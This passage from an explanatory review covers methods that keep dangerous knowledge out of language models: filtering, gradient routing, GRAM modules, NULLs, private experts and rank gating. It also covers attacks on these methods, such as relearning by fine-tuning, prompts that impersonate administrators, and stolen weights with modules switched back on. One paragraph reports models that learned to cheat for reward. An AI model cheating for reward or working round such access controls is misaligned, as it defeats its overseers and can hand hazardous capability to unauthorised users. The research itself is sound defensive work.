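They therefore label individual tokens, and the model doesn't learn to predict the flagged ones. A stricter version also replaces those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology. For any given loss of ability in medicine, filtering tokens harmed biology less than filtering documents did.

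With token filtering, the largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

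Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got larger. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the opposite, because larger models learn more from each example and might need only a handful of missed documents to learn what was filtered out. It cites research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Rathi and Radford's result is more direct evidence about ordinary knowledge, but commercial models are hundreds of times larger than theirs. They also found that a poor classifier could still be highly effective if they set it to flag more text and used enough computing power for pretraining, though flagging more text also removes more harmless text.

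### Gradient routing

Gradient routing uses the same labels but keeps the hazardous documents in the training data. Normally, every document adjusts weights throughout the model. Gradient routing blocks the gradient from documents labelled hazardous everywhere except in a small reserved part of the model, so they can adjust only that part. The developer deletes it after training.

The case for routing labelled documents instead of simply dropping them rests on an effect that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call absorption, in which related material that nobody labelled tends to end up in the reserved part too. In one experiment, they routed what the model learned about a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that the model passes from layer to layer. After training, the other tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas"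 and "Sacramento", though the researchers had not routed any of these.

They also trained a small model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra units to some layers and routed the forest stories to them. After training, they deleted these units and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed the subject more effectively than filtering did.

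### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a small part of every layer: one of its 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of its several thousand hidden units. The weights belonging to these are θ_forget, and all the others are θ_retain. The masking rule depends on a document's label:

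| Label | Weights in use while the model reads | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| On the subject | All | θ_forget only |
| Not on the subject | θ_retain only, with θ_forget set to zero | θ_retain only |
| None, or uncertain | All | All |

For a document on the subject, training computes the whole gradient and then sets the part for the general weights, θ_retain, to zero, so that those weights don't learn the subject. For a document that is definitely not on the subject, training runs the model without θ_forget, so deleting those weights later does little harm. After training, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero. Cloud and colleagues instead blocked gradients at the activations, which distorted the updates to weights that were supposed to learn and let some knowledge of the subject leak into the general weights.

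The reserved weights also learn a lot from hazardous documents that have no label, even though the rule doesn't cover those documents. Training on labelled documents has already made these weights good at the subject, so an unlabelled document on the same subject activates them strongly. The size of a weight's update depends partly on how active its inputs are, so the reserved weights get even better at the subject and the process reinforces itself. They probably also leave fewer mistakes for the general weights to correct.

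Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They turned off all masking and measured how much each language would change each group of weights. Spanish had a far larger effect on the reserved weights than English did, as the explanation predicts. But the two languages had about equally large effects on the general weights, even though those weights had learned little Spanish. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

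### Experiments with missing labels

To find out how much Spanish reached the general weights, the researchers left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With a fifth unlabelled, the model saw 144 million tokens of Spanish without masking. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked through. A filter, by contrast, lets through everything it misses. Leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

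The method slows the model's learning of everything else. When 1 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model ended up about as good at English as a filtered model 80 per cent of the way through training, but almost as weak at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter.

English and Spanish are much easier to separate than biology and medicine. For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using the site's automatic topic labels. They compared their method with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

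The table shows each result as a percentage of computing power lost. A figure of 95 means that the model did only as well on that subject as an unfiltered model trained with 5 per cent of the computing power, and a negative figure means that it did better than the unfiltered model. The last column shows how many steps of fine-tuning it took to bring performance in biology back to the unfiltered model's level.

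| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 | 350 |

A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 50 steps to relearn it. Relearning tests often lack a baseline model that never learned the subject, but the models trained with the two filters came close to that. The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking took as long to relearn biology as they did, so by this test the method removed the subject, while RMU suppressed it. Some of the removal may have been shallow, because among models with equal general knowledge, biology came back faster at first under Selective Gradient Masking than under the weak filter, though the two later converged.

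The advantage over filtering is less clear. Selective Gradient Masking cut the remaining biology to the equivalent of 1 per cent of the computing power, compared with 5 per cent for the weak filter, but the damage to medicine and related fields was 38 per cent rather than 7. A developer who cares about medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering looks practical here, but they expect it to do worse with large commercial models, which could learn from the few articles that get through. Their own models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so all these results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it could help anyone do something dangerous.

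The method can also produce two models from one training run. The developer deletes the reserved weights from the public version and keeps a complete copy for approved users. With the standard settings, the complete copy was poor at biology, equivalent to an unfiltered model trained with 15 per cent of the computing power, because biology articles had trained only a small fraction of its weights. The researchers then reserved more units and masked fewer of the other weights. This raised the complete copy's figure to 70 per cent, but the public version kept somewhat more biology than before, at 12 per cent.

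### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Biology at least has its own vocabulary and literature, whereas hacking shares most of its material with ordinary programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking and defensive security as a case where nobody knows how well filtering works. Two months after that paper, in October 2026, Moonshot provided some evidence from a commercial model.

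Moonshot noticed that its models got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws with further training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security data in two stages of training. Mid-training, which comes between pretraining and the final fine-tuning, had security material mixed into its general data. Reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, included a set of security tasks. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

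It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

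The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model still improved on K3 by about five-sixths as much as the uncut version did. It seems more likely that most of this improvement came from training on ordinary programming than that a lot of security data escaped the cuts. Exploiting a flaw involves reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does with unexpected input, and trying things until something works. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs, and Moonshot was training the model to get better at fixing bugs.

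O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but doubt that it works for general tendencies such as toxicity. Writing exploits depends on some precise knowledge, such as how a particular operating system protects its memory, but much of the rest is general skill. Filtering out that skill too would mean dropping so much ordinary code that the model would be far less useful to programmers. K3.1 Pro clearly kept plenty of programming ability after the cuts. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Without a score for the uncut version, it's unclear whether the cuts reduced that ability.

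Moonshot's comparison only partly tests filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started from weights that could already solve a third of the tasks. General coding practice may have taught it to make better use of security knowledge it already had. Filtering from the start of pretraining might have achieved more, but it would have required a new pretraining run for a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

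Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid advancing what freely available models could do, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. The cuts therefore kept K3.1 Pro from setting a new high among the open models Moonshot reported, but did little to limit what an attacker could download.

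Moonshot also argued that defenders need these abilities, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review. Once the weights were public, it could not give defenders the full version and everyone else the reduced one, so it had to choose one level of hacking skill for both.

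## Modules that can be switched off for each user

Selective Gradient Masking gives a developer two models from one training run, but a developer with several sensitive subjects needs more than two. The biosecurity laboratory should have access to virology but doesn't need nuclear physics, and the reverse is true for a reactor designer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that puts each subject in its own removable part of the model, called a module. Anthropic's post on an "off switch" for dual-use knowledge is based on this research.

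### How GRAM trains the modules

GRAM starts from a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Besides its attention heads, each layer of a Transformer has a block of hidden units, which processes each token separately. GRAM keeps that block as the core and adds a much smaller block beside it for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment, the core block had 6,400 hidden units per layer and each of the four modules had 640. The layer adds together the outputs of whichever blocks are on:

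h_out = E_core(h_in) + m₁ · E₁(h_in) + m₂ · E₂(h_in) + m₃ · E₃(h_in) + m₄ · E₄(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the blocks, each E is one block's calculation, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. The core has no switch.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which weights the model uses to predict the next token and which weights are then updated. In the table, "general weights" means all weights outside the modules, including those in the core blocks and attention heads. The percentages come from the main experiment.

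| Text in the batch | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| General | General weights, plus one random module in 20 per cent of batches | All the weights in use |
| A sensitive subject, such as virology | General weights and the virology module | The virology module every time, the general weights in 50 per cent of batches |

Turning on a random module for some of the general training text makes the model less sensitive to which modules are on. Otherwise, a laboratory that kept the virology module might get a model that was worse at everything else.

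The 50 per cent in the second row is a compromise. Anthropic's summary describes a simpler rule, under which training freezes the general weights whenever the text is on a sensitive subject. That isolates the subject best, but it also keeps anything more widely useful in the text out of the general weights. In the main experiment, the general weights were updated on half of the sensitive batches, so the design allowed some virology into them.

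When the finished model is in use, the developer sets the switch to 0 for each subject that a user isn't allowed to access. Deleting the weights of that subject's module would have exactly the same effect on the answers.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first train a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size that learns from all the data. Its loss on each subject falls as training goes on, so for any given loss they can work out when the baseline reached it. The compute ratio is

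steps the baseline needed to reach the tested model's loss ÷ steps that correspond to the baseline's final loss

Fitting the curve L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α) to the baseline's loss after s steps and solving for s gives the number of steps. Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps and its loss on virology text follows L(s) = 7 · s^(−0.1), reaching 2.60 at the end of training. A GRAM model without its virology module has a loss of 2.80 on the same text. Solving 7 · s^(−0.1) = 2.80 gives s = 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,540 steps. The compute ratio is 9,540 / 20,000, or 0.48.

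A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the baseline, and a ratio above 1 means it is better. The results for Selective Gradient Masking give the share lost instead, so "95 per cent of computing power lost" would be a ratio of 0.05.

In the worked example, the loss rose by less than 8 per cent while the ratio fell by half. A ratio of 0.5 still indicates considerable knowledge of virology, because a model learns a good deal of the subject in the first half of its training. The more useful comparison is with a model trained on filtered data, whose ratio shows how much of the subject can be learned from the general text.

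### Children's stories

The first test used a model with 26 million weights, trained on two million computer-written children's stories covering 48 topics. Deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions had modules, and the other 44 topics were the general data. For comparison, the researchers trained five models on filtered data, one on the general topics alone and four on the general topics plus one of the module topics each.

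GRAM matched the filtered models closely. On stories about aliens, its ratio was 0.99 with the alien module on and 0.69 with all the modules off, and the corresponding filtered models scored the same. In one prompt, a boy woke before dawn to a strange whirring outside. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. On other topics, switching off the module had little effect. The ratio for stories about bygone eras was still 0.90 without their module, and it was also 0.90 for the model trained without those stories, so a model must be able to learn nearly everything needed to predict them from the other stories.

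The researchers also used the stories to test the training settings. When the general weights never learned from the four special topics, the ratio on removed topics was 0.69, but general text scored only 0.90 and retained topics 0.88. When they always learned from those topics, general text rose to 0.97 and retained topics to 1.04, but removed topics also rose, to 0.89. The random modules also needed a middle setting. After training without random modules, general text scored 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one on. When one was on for every general batch in training, the core came to depend on having a module, and its score with every module off fell to 0.79.

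### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. Each of four dual-use subjects added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 per cent of the total. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language that the researchers removed from the general data and used as a stand-in for specialised code.

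They compared GRAM with three main alternatives:

- Filtering trained five separate models, one on the general data alone and four with one subject added.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) took a model trained on the general data alone, froze it, and trained a small add-on called an adapter for each subject. An adapter is a pair of narrow matrices, as in SCALPEL, but here it adds an ability instead of cancelling one. A developer can attach or detach it like a GRAM module.
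- MaxEnt, an unlearning method, fine-tuned the finished baseline to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when it read text on a removed subject.

The table gives average compute ratios over five configurations, one with all four subjects removed and four with one subject kept.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after relearning |
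|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

For the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and took its best result. MaxEnt had looked like the most thorough method, but fine-tuning brought it most of the way back to the baseline, so it had mainly suppressed the model's knowledge of the subjects. Similarly, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined individual hidden units in models that had unlearned hacking knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide that knowledge rather than remove it.

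Filtering, LoRA and GRAM resisted the attack much better. GRAM regained slightly more capability than filtering did (0.09 against 0.05), perhaps because its general weights had learned from half the sensitive batches. The attack was mild, though. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text to attack their filtered models.

GRAM outperforms filtering on the subjects that are kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this lead to transfer between subjects, because GRAM learns from all four while each filtered model learns from at most one. But they also trained GRAM on the dual-use text at three or four times that text's share of the data, which probably explains part of the lead.

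The averages combine very different results for the removed subjects. With only the virology module on, Roland and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. LoRA gave similar ratios of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72, even though its frozen base model had never trained on any of the dual-use data. Most of the remaining ability must therefore have come from the general data. The researchers had removed Lisp from that data, but they labelled text by its source, so a web page about viruses or hacking counted as general. A ratio of 0.76 is a poor result for a developer who wants to withhold hacking skill, and it is consistent with what happened when Moonshot cut the security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

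### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, using more data for the larger models. The table shows three of these sizes, with virology kept and the other three subjects removed.

| Weights | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering after relearning | GRAM after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
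| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM and LoRA both stayed close to filtering at every model size. Removal also seems to become more durable as models grow, but part of that comes from the test, in which the attacker always had half a million tokens per subject. That is about a fifth of the smallest model's training text on each subject, but only about 0.2 per cent of the largest model's.

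Although the ratios fall as models grow, Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Each ratio compares a model with a baseline of the same size, and the larger baselines are far better. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the largest baseline used about 10,000 times as much as the smallest. Even 0.42 of that is more than 4,000 times the compute used to train the smallest model. What an attacker can do with a model depends on its absolute ability, so a ratio that is low enough for one generation of models may be too high for the next.

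GRAM's ratio on virology, the subject it kept, rose from 1.02 at 2 billion weights to 1.51 at 5 billion, but the second figure is misleading. In the smaller runs, general text diluted the updates to the modules, so the researchers added extra dual-use text to compensate. They fixed the dilution for the largest run but left the extra text in. They believe that with better settings GRAM would have scored about the same as filtering, which reached 1.01. The results at the two largest sizes each come from a single run.

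### Sixteen configurations from one run

Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 combinations. Filtering would need 16 training runs to produce the same range of models, and 32 if a fifth subject were added. GRAM would handle the fifth subject by adding one more module to the same run.

The saving is real only if the modules still work when several are on at once, and the main experiment trained GRAM with at most one on at a time. With all four on, GRAM's ratio on virology was 0.95, compared with 0.99 for the virology module alone, and its ratio on general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90. LoRA did much worse with all four adapters attached, dropping from 0.95 to 0.78 on virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 on general text.

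A likely reason is that each LoRA adapter learned its corrections with no other adapter attached. When a layer adds up four sets of corrections, later layers receive activations that none of the adapters were trained on. The same is true of GRAM's modules, but GRAM's core was still learning while different modules were switched on and off, so it could adjust to them. LoRA's base model had stopped learning before the adapters existed. Roland and colleagues say they can't yet clearly explain the difference. They also report results for only six of the 16 settings: all modules off, each one alone, and all four on.

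LoRA is otherwise a serious alternative. According to an earlier abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the method, then called GR-MoE, preserved capabilities better than LoRA. But in the final version, LoRA with a well-chosen mix of data did about as well in the main experiment. LoRA is also simpler, since it needs only one filtered model and some ordinary fine-tuning.

The switches can also take values between 0 and 1. When the researchers gradually raised one module's multiplier from 0 to 1, the model's ability in that subject rose steadily and its performance on general text stayed flat. A developer could use this to give some users part of a capability.

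### When half the labels are missing

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with missing labels by removing the labels from half the training data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general. GRAM switched on every module for it and updated all the weights, relying on absorption to draw the unlabelled virology into the virology module.

| Method | General text | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after relearning |
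|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removed much more than the other two, which is the best evidence for using it over LoRA. But its lead over filtering shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 after relearning, so a good part of the extra removal was shallow. The researchers also chose the missing labels without regard to content, whereas real labelling errors would probably cluster in hard cases, such as papers on the border between general biology and virology. The researchers list such errors as an open question.

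### From base models to products

All these results come from base models, which have only been pretrained. A developer would still have to fine-tune the model to follow instructions and would usually train it further with reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this later training would strengthen or weaken the separation. It could easily weaken it if, for example, the fine-tuning data included conversations about viruses, because ordinary fine-tuning would add knowledge about viruses to the general weights.

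Some evidence suggests that routing can work at this later stage. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) trained models in settings where they could score well by cheating. An imperfect monitor flagged some of the cheating, and the flagged examples updated only a set of added weights. Deleting these weights reduced or stopped the cheating in models with up to 8 billion weights. But confining cheating as a model learns it is a different problem from keeping virology knowledge confined while the rest of the model changes.

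Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. All the measurements are of next-token prediction, so they don't show whether a user without the virology module would get less help with a real task. Some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate it cleanly, and the cybersecurity result suggests this is already a problem.

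A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection to Roland and colleagues' work, asking whether removal would still help once models could learn continually or work out the missing knowledge. The reply was that a company that keeps its weights private can monitor prompts, and that an attacker who has to supply a virology library needs more computing power than one who doesn't. This is a reasonable defence for a model on guarded servers, but a company can't monitor prompts to copies of a model that other people run after its weights are published.

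### NULLs: removing one source among millions

GRAM's modules suit a small number of broad subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), published in June 2026, a month before GRAM appeared, describes related models, called NULLs, that can switch off any one of millions of documents. In the Wikipedia model, each layer has 500 hidden units that every document uses and a pool of 8,000 more, called sinks. Each article uses 100 of the sinks, and a random-number generator picks them based on the article's title. Because articles can share sinks, the pool doesn't have to grow with the number of articles.

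Unlike GRAM, NULLs don't block any gradients. The shared units can learn everything, but updates from other articles keep disturbing what they learn about any one article. An article's sinks are disturbed less because each sink is active for only about one article in 80. They therefore learn the facts that appear only in that article sooner than the shared units do, which leaves little error for the shared units to correct. Facts that appear in many articles still build up in the shared units.

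Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. To test whether the model knew a fact, they divided the probability it gave the right answer by the average probability it gave several plausible wrong ones. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, this ratio fell sharply for facts found only in the first article and hardly changed for facts that also appeared in other articles. A model retrained without the first article gave nearly the same results.

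They also tested a larger subject, the seven Harry Potter books, which they added as one more source to a collection of web text sorted by topic into 5,000 clusters. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model relearned the books at about the same pace as a model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning undid a standard unlearning method within ten steps. This is good evidence of removal, although a set of novels is easier to separate from the rest of the web than virology is.

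The developer has to define the sources before training, and this matters most for permanent deletion. Deleting one article's 100 sinks also removes about one sink from any other article. But if virology were spread over 1,000 separately labelled articles, deleting all their sinks would destroy nearly the whole pool. A given sink has a 79/80 chance of surviving each article's deletion, so its chance of surviving all 1,000 is (79/80)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000003. The developer would have to treat virology as a single source from the start, as Ghosal and colleagues did with Harry Potter.

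### Adding modules to a finished model

GRAM and NULLs both require a new pretraining run, but two other methods start from an already trained mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative blocks of hidden units, called experts. A learned component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents REX, a method that moves hazardous knowledge from a model's existing experts into removable ones. On Qwen3.5, REX lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent and the MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2. RMU lowered the biology score only to 44.1 but left MMLU unchanged. On Gemma 4, RMU did better than REX on both tests. These scores were measured without a relearning attack, so they don't show whether REX moved the knowledge or only hid it.

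Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, leave the original experts as they are and add new ones. They froze Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, added 16 private experts to each of two layers, and trained only these, on examples of using software tools. Before the router chooses, the system adds a number to each expert's score:

- for an authorised request, 0 for the private experts and −∞ for the public ones
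- for any other request, 0 for the public experts and −∞ for the private ones

An expert with a score of −∞ can never be among the highest-scoring, regardless of the prompt. Permission comes from the developer's account system, not from the text of the request. If it is missing or garbled, the system treats the request as unauthorised. As long as that system works correctly, an unauthorised request never runs a private expert.

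Huang and Singh tested this guarantee in 64 scenarios, including prompts that impersonated administrators, malformed permissions, and batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests. In the 96 cases where the system should have refused access, no private expert ran. They also put a LoRA adapter behind a software switch. With the switch off, parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times, compared with about 2.9 million times with it on. This leak is tiny and may be specific to their software, but a developer who didn't count the runs would not have known about it.

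The private experts raised the success rate from 50.7 to 72.0 per cent on one set of tool-use problems, but on a harder set it fell from 15.0 to 14.4 per cent.

The guarantee covers only what the private experts learned. A user without permission still gets the original model with all its public experts. Huang and Singh therefore warn developers not to present a refusal as proof that the user cannot access the ability. If the public experts already contain virology knowledge, locking a private virology expert does not remove it. To withhold virology by this method, a developer would have to start with a model that never learned it, such as one trained on filtered data. LoRA adapters added to a filtered model use the same approach.

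### If someone steals the weights

In all these methods, software on the developer's servers decides which modules are on. A thief who takes the weights with every module attached can turn them all on without retraining the model. With GRAM, this means setting four numbers to 1. With NULLs, anyone who has the generator can work out a source's sinks from the source's name. Huang and Singh state that their guarantee assumes the attacker cannot alter the weights or the machine that runs them.

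A developer can reduce this risk by storing the modules separately. Each module in the 800-million-weight GRAM model had about 49 million weights, so a developer could easily keep the virology module only on a few closely guarded machines that serve approved laboratories. A thief who broke into the public servers would then get a model whose virology capability is roughly as hard to restore as a filtered model's. But the developer could no longer serve every user from the same machines, and being able to do so is part of GRAM's appeal. For open-weight models, Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules before release.

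## Setting levels of access inside one set of weights

GRAM and NULLs give each sensitive subject its own part of the model, so the developer has to plan for those subjects before pretraining. Rank gating can be added to a finished model with only a fairly short round of fine-tuning on general text. It limits how much of each weight matrix the model can use for a given request.

The idea comes from computer security, where Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. In an ordinary computer system, a privilege is a definite action, such as opening a file. Machine learning has no obvious equivalent, as *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) points out, so somebody has to decide what counts as a privilege. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues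 (2026) define privilege as the range of calculations a language model can carry out while it answers. They call a model with adjustable privilege a least-privilege language model.

### Withdrawing part of a weight matrix

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Rauba and colleagues replace W with the product of two other matrices, B and A, which they can write as a sum:

W ≈ B · A = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_R a_R

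Each a is a row of A, and each b is a column of B. The row a₁ turns the layer's input into a single number, and the column b₁ turns that number into a contribution to the layer's output. The layer adds up R of these contributions, where R is the full rank. At level r, it adds up only the first r.

Because terms always drop out from the end, each level contains all the terms of the level below it and some more. The layer could in principle compute anything at a higher level that it can compute at a lower one. The developer can reverse the restriction at any time because all the terms stay in storage.

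Simply cutting terms from a finished model ruins its predictions long before the rank gets low. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to work at many ranks. Each training step measures the loss twice, once at the full rank R and once at a random lower rank r, and combines the two:

L_total = e^(−s_R) · L(R) + s_R + e^(−s_r) · L(r) + s_r

The model learns s for each rank along with its weights. For a given loss L, e^(−s) · L + s is smallest when e^(−s) = 1/L, so a rank with a large loss gets a small multiplier. Without this adjustment, the weakest low-rank versions would dominate training.

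Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*, developed this training to save computing power. One of their adapted models could run on half the computation and lose only 5 percentage points of accuracy. The training is an awkward starting point for access control because it makes every lower level as good as possible at predicting general text and does nothing to make a lower level worse at virology in particular.

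### Choosing a level for each request

A least-privilege system has three components. A monitor collects signals about a request, such as its wording or the user's role. An allocator is a rule that turns those signals into a level of access, and an enforcer runs the model at that level. For the biosecurity laboratory, the allocator could grant full rank based on the account.

In the experiments, the allocator saw only the prompt. Rauba and colleagues tested five rules on simple puzzles, such as deciding whether a string of letters contains "aba". The table gives the results for that puzzle on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, averaged over accuracy targets of 80, 90 and 95 per cent.

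| Allocator's rule | Average rank | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the highest level | 896 | 100 |
| Always use the lowest level | 56 | 78 |
| Use the lowest fixed level that met the target in earlier tests | 299 | 93 |
| Start at the lowest level and go up step by step while the model is uncertain | 178 | 90 |
| Start at the lowest level and jump to the highest if the model is uncertain | 353 | 90 |

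The step-by-step rule kept 90 per cent accuracy with a fifth of the full rank, though it had to run the model several times when the model was uncertain about a question. The rule would do the opposite of what is needed for withholding dangerous knowledge, because a hard question about pathogens would make the model uncertain and the rule would then grant more access. To prevent this, a developer would first have to set a maximum level of access for each account.

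Rank is also a poor guide to ability. On the same puzzle, Llama 3.2 1B scored 97 per cent using only 128 of its 2,048 terms. Rauba and colleagues call privilege a proxy and don't claim that any rank corresponds to a particular capability.

Lowering the rank can improve a model. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) cut the rank in a single layer of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and raised its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3 to 24.1 per cent. The gains came mainly on facts that were rare in the training data, and the researchers suggest that the discarded terms had been adding noise that obscured these facts. In *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) report gains of up to 24.6 points from a refined version of the method. Both groups were looking for cuts that helped, so gains this large are probably unusual. Still, a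 developer might want to withhold a rare fact that the full model can't quite recall, and a lower access level could make the model able to recall it.

To restrict one subject rather than weaken the whole model, Rauba and colleagues lowered the rank of one matrix at a time in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most of these cuts made no noticeable difference, but a few hurt performance on particular subjects. The researchers then searched for combinations of cuts and found some that lowered the model's chemistry score, or its chemistry and biology scores, while largely preserving its scores on the other subjects tested. They don't report testing these combinations on questions the search hadn't used.

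They also tested whether a low rank stops a calculation or only hides its result. They told Pythia-1B, another small model, to refuse to say whether a row of brackets was balanced and to write a poem about the moon instead. At ranks of 512 and above, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's activations. At ranks of 64 and below, the classifier did little better than guessing, so the model had apparently stopped working out the answer. This is good evidence about a severe cut across the whole model on a toy problem, but weaker evidence about a few narrow cuts aimed at chemistry. In both cases the complete weights still contain the ability, so rank gating is a form of suppression.

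### A profile of levels for each user

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, September 2026) extended the method from one overall level to a separate level for each adjustable matrix, which it calls a coordinate. Vanagas had also worked on *No More, No Less*. A user's profile lists a level for each coordinate, and the developer's account system decides which profile a user gets.

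Two operations combine profiles. The meet takes the lower of the two levels at each coordinate, and the join takes the higher. Suppose a model has two coordinates with levels from 0 to 9, where 9 is full access. The profile (3, 9) weakens biology, and (9, 5) weakens chemistry:

meet = (min(3, 9), min(9, 5)) = (3, 5)

join = (max(3, 9), max(9, 5)) = (9, 9)

A user whom the developer bars from both subjects gets the meet, (3, 5). The join of two profiles is the lowest profile that is at least as high as both. Vanagas and colleagues use it to represent what two users, one with each profile, can reach by sharing their answers, which here is full access.

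Neither user's model runs at (9, 9), so the pair may fall somewhat short of that level. But the proof shows that they can do at least as well on every subject as the better of their two models, by sending each question to whichever model is better for it. A cautious developer should test whether a subject is out of reach at the join and whether the model is still useful at the meet.

Pooling matters most when the developer wants to keep a subject from both users. If a search gave one user (3, 9) and the other (9, 2), and each profile weakened biology on its own, their join would again be (9, 9). The developer can avoid this by giving everyone the same biology restriction. For example, the join of (3, 9) and (3, 5) is (3, 9), which still restricts biology.

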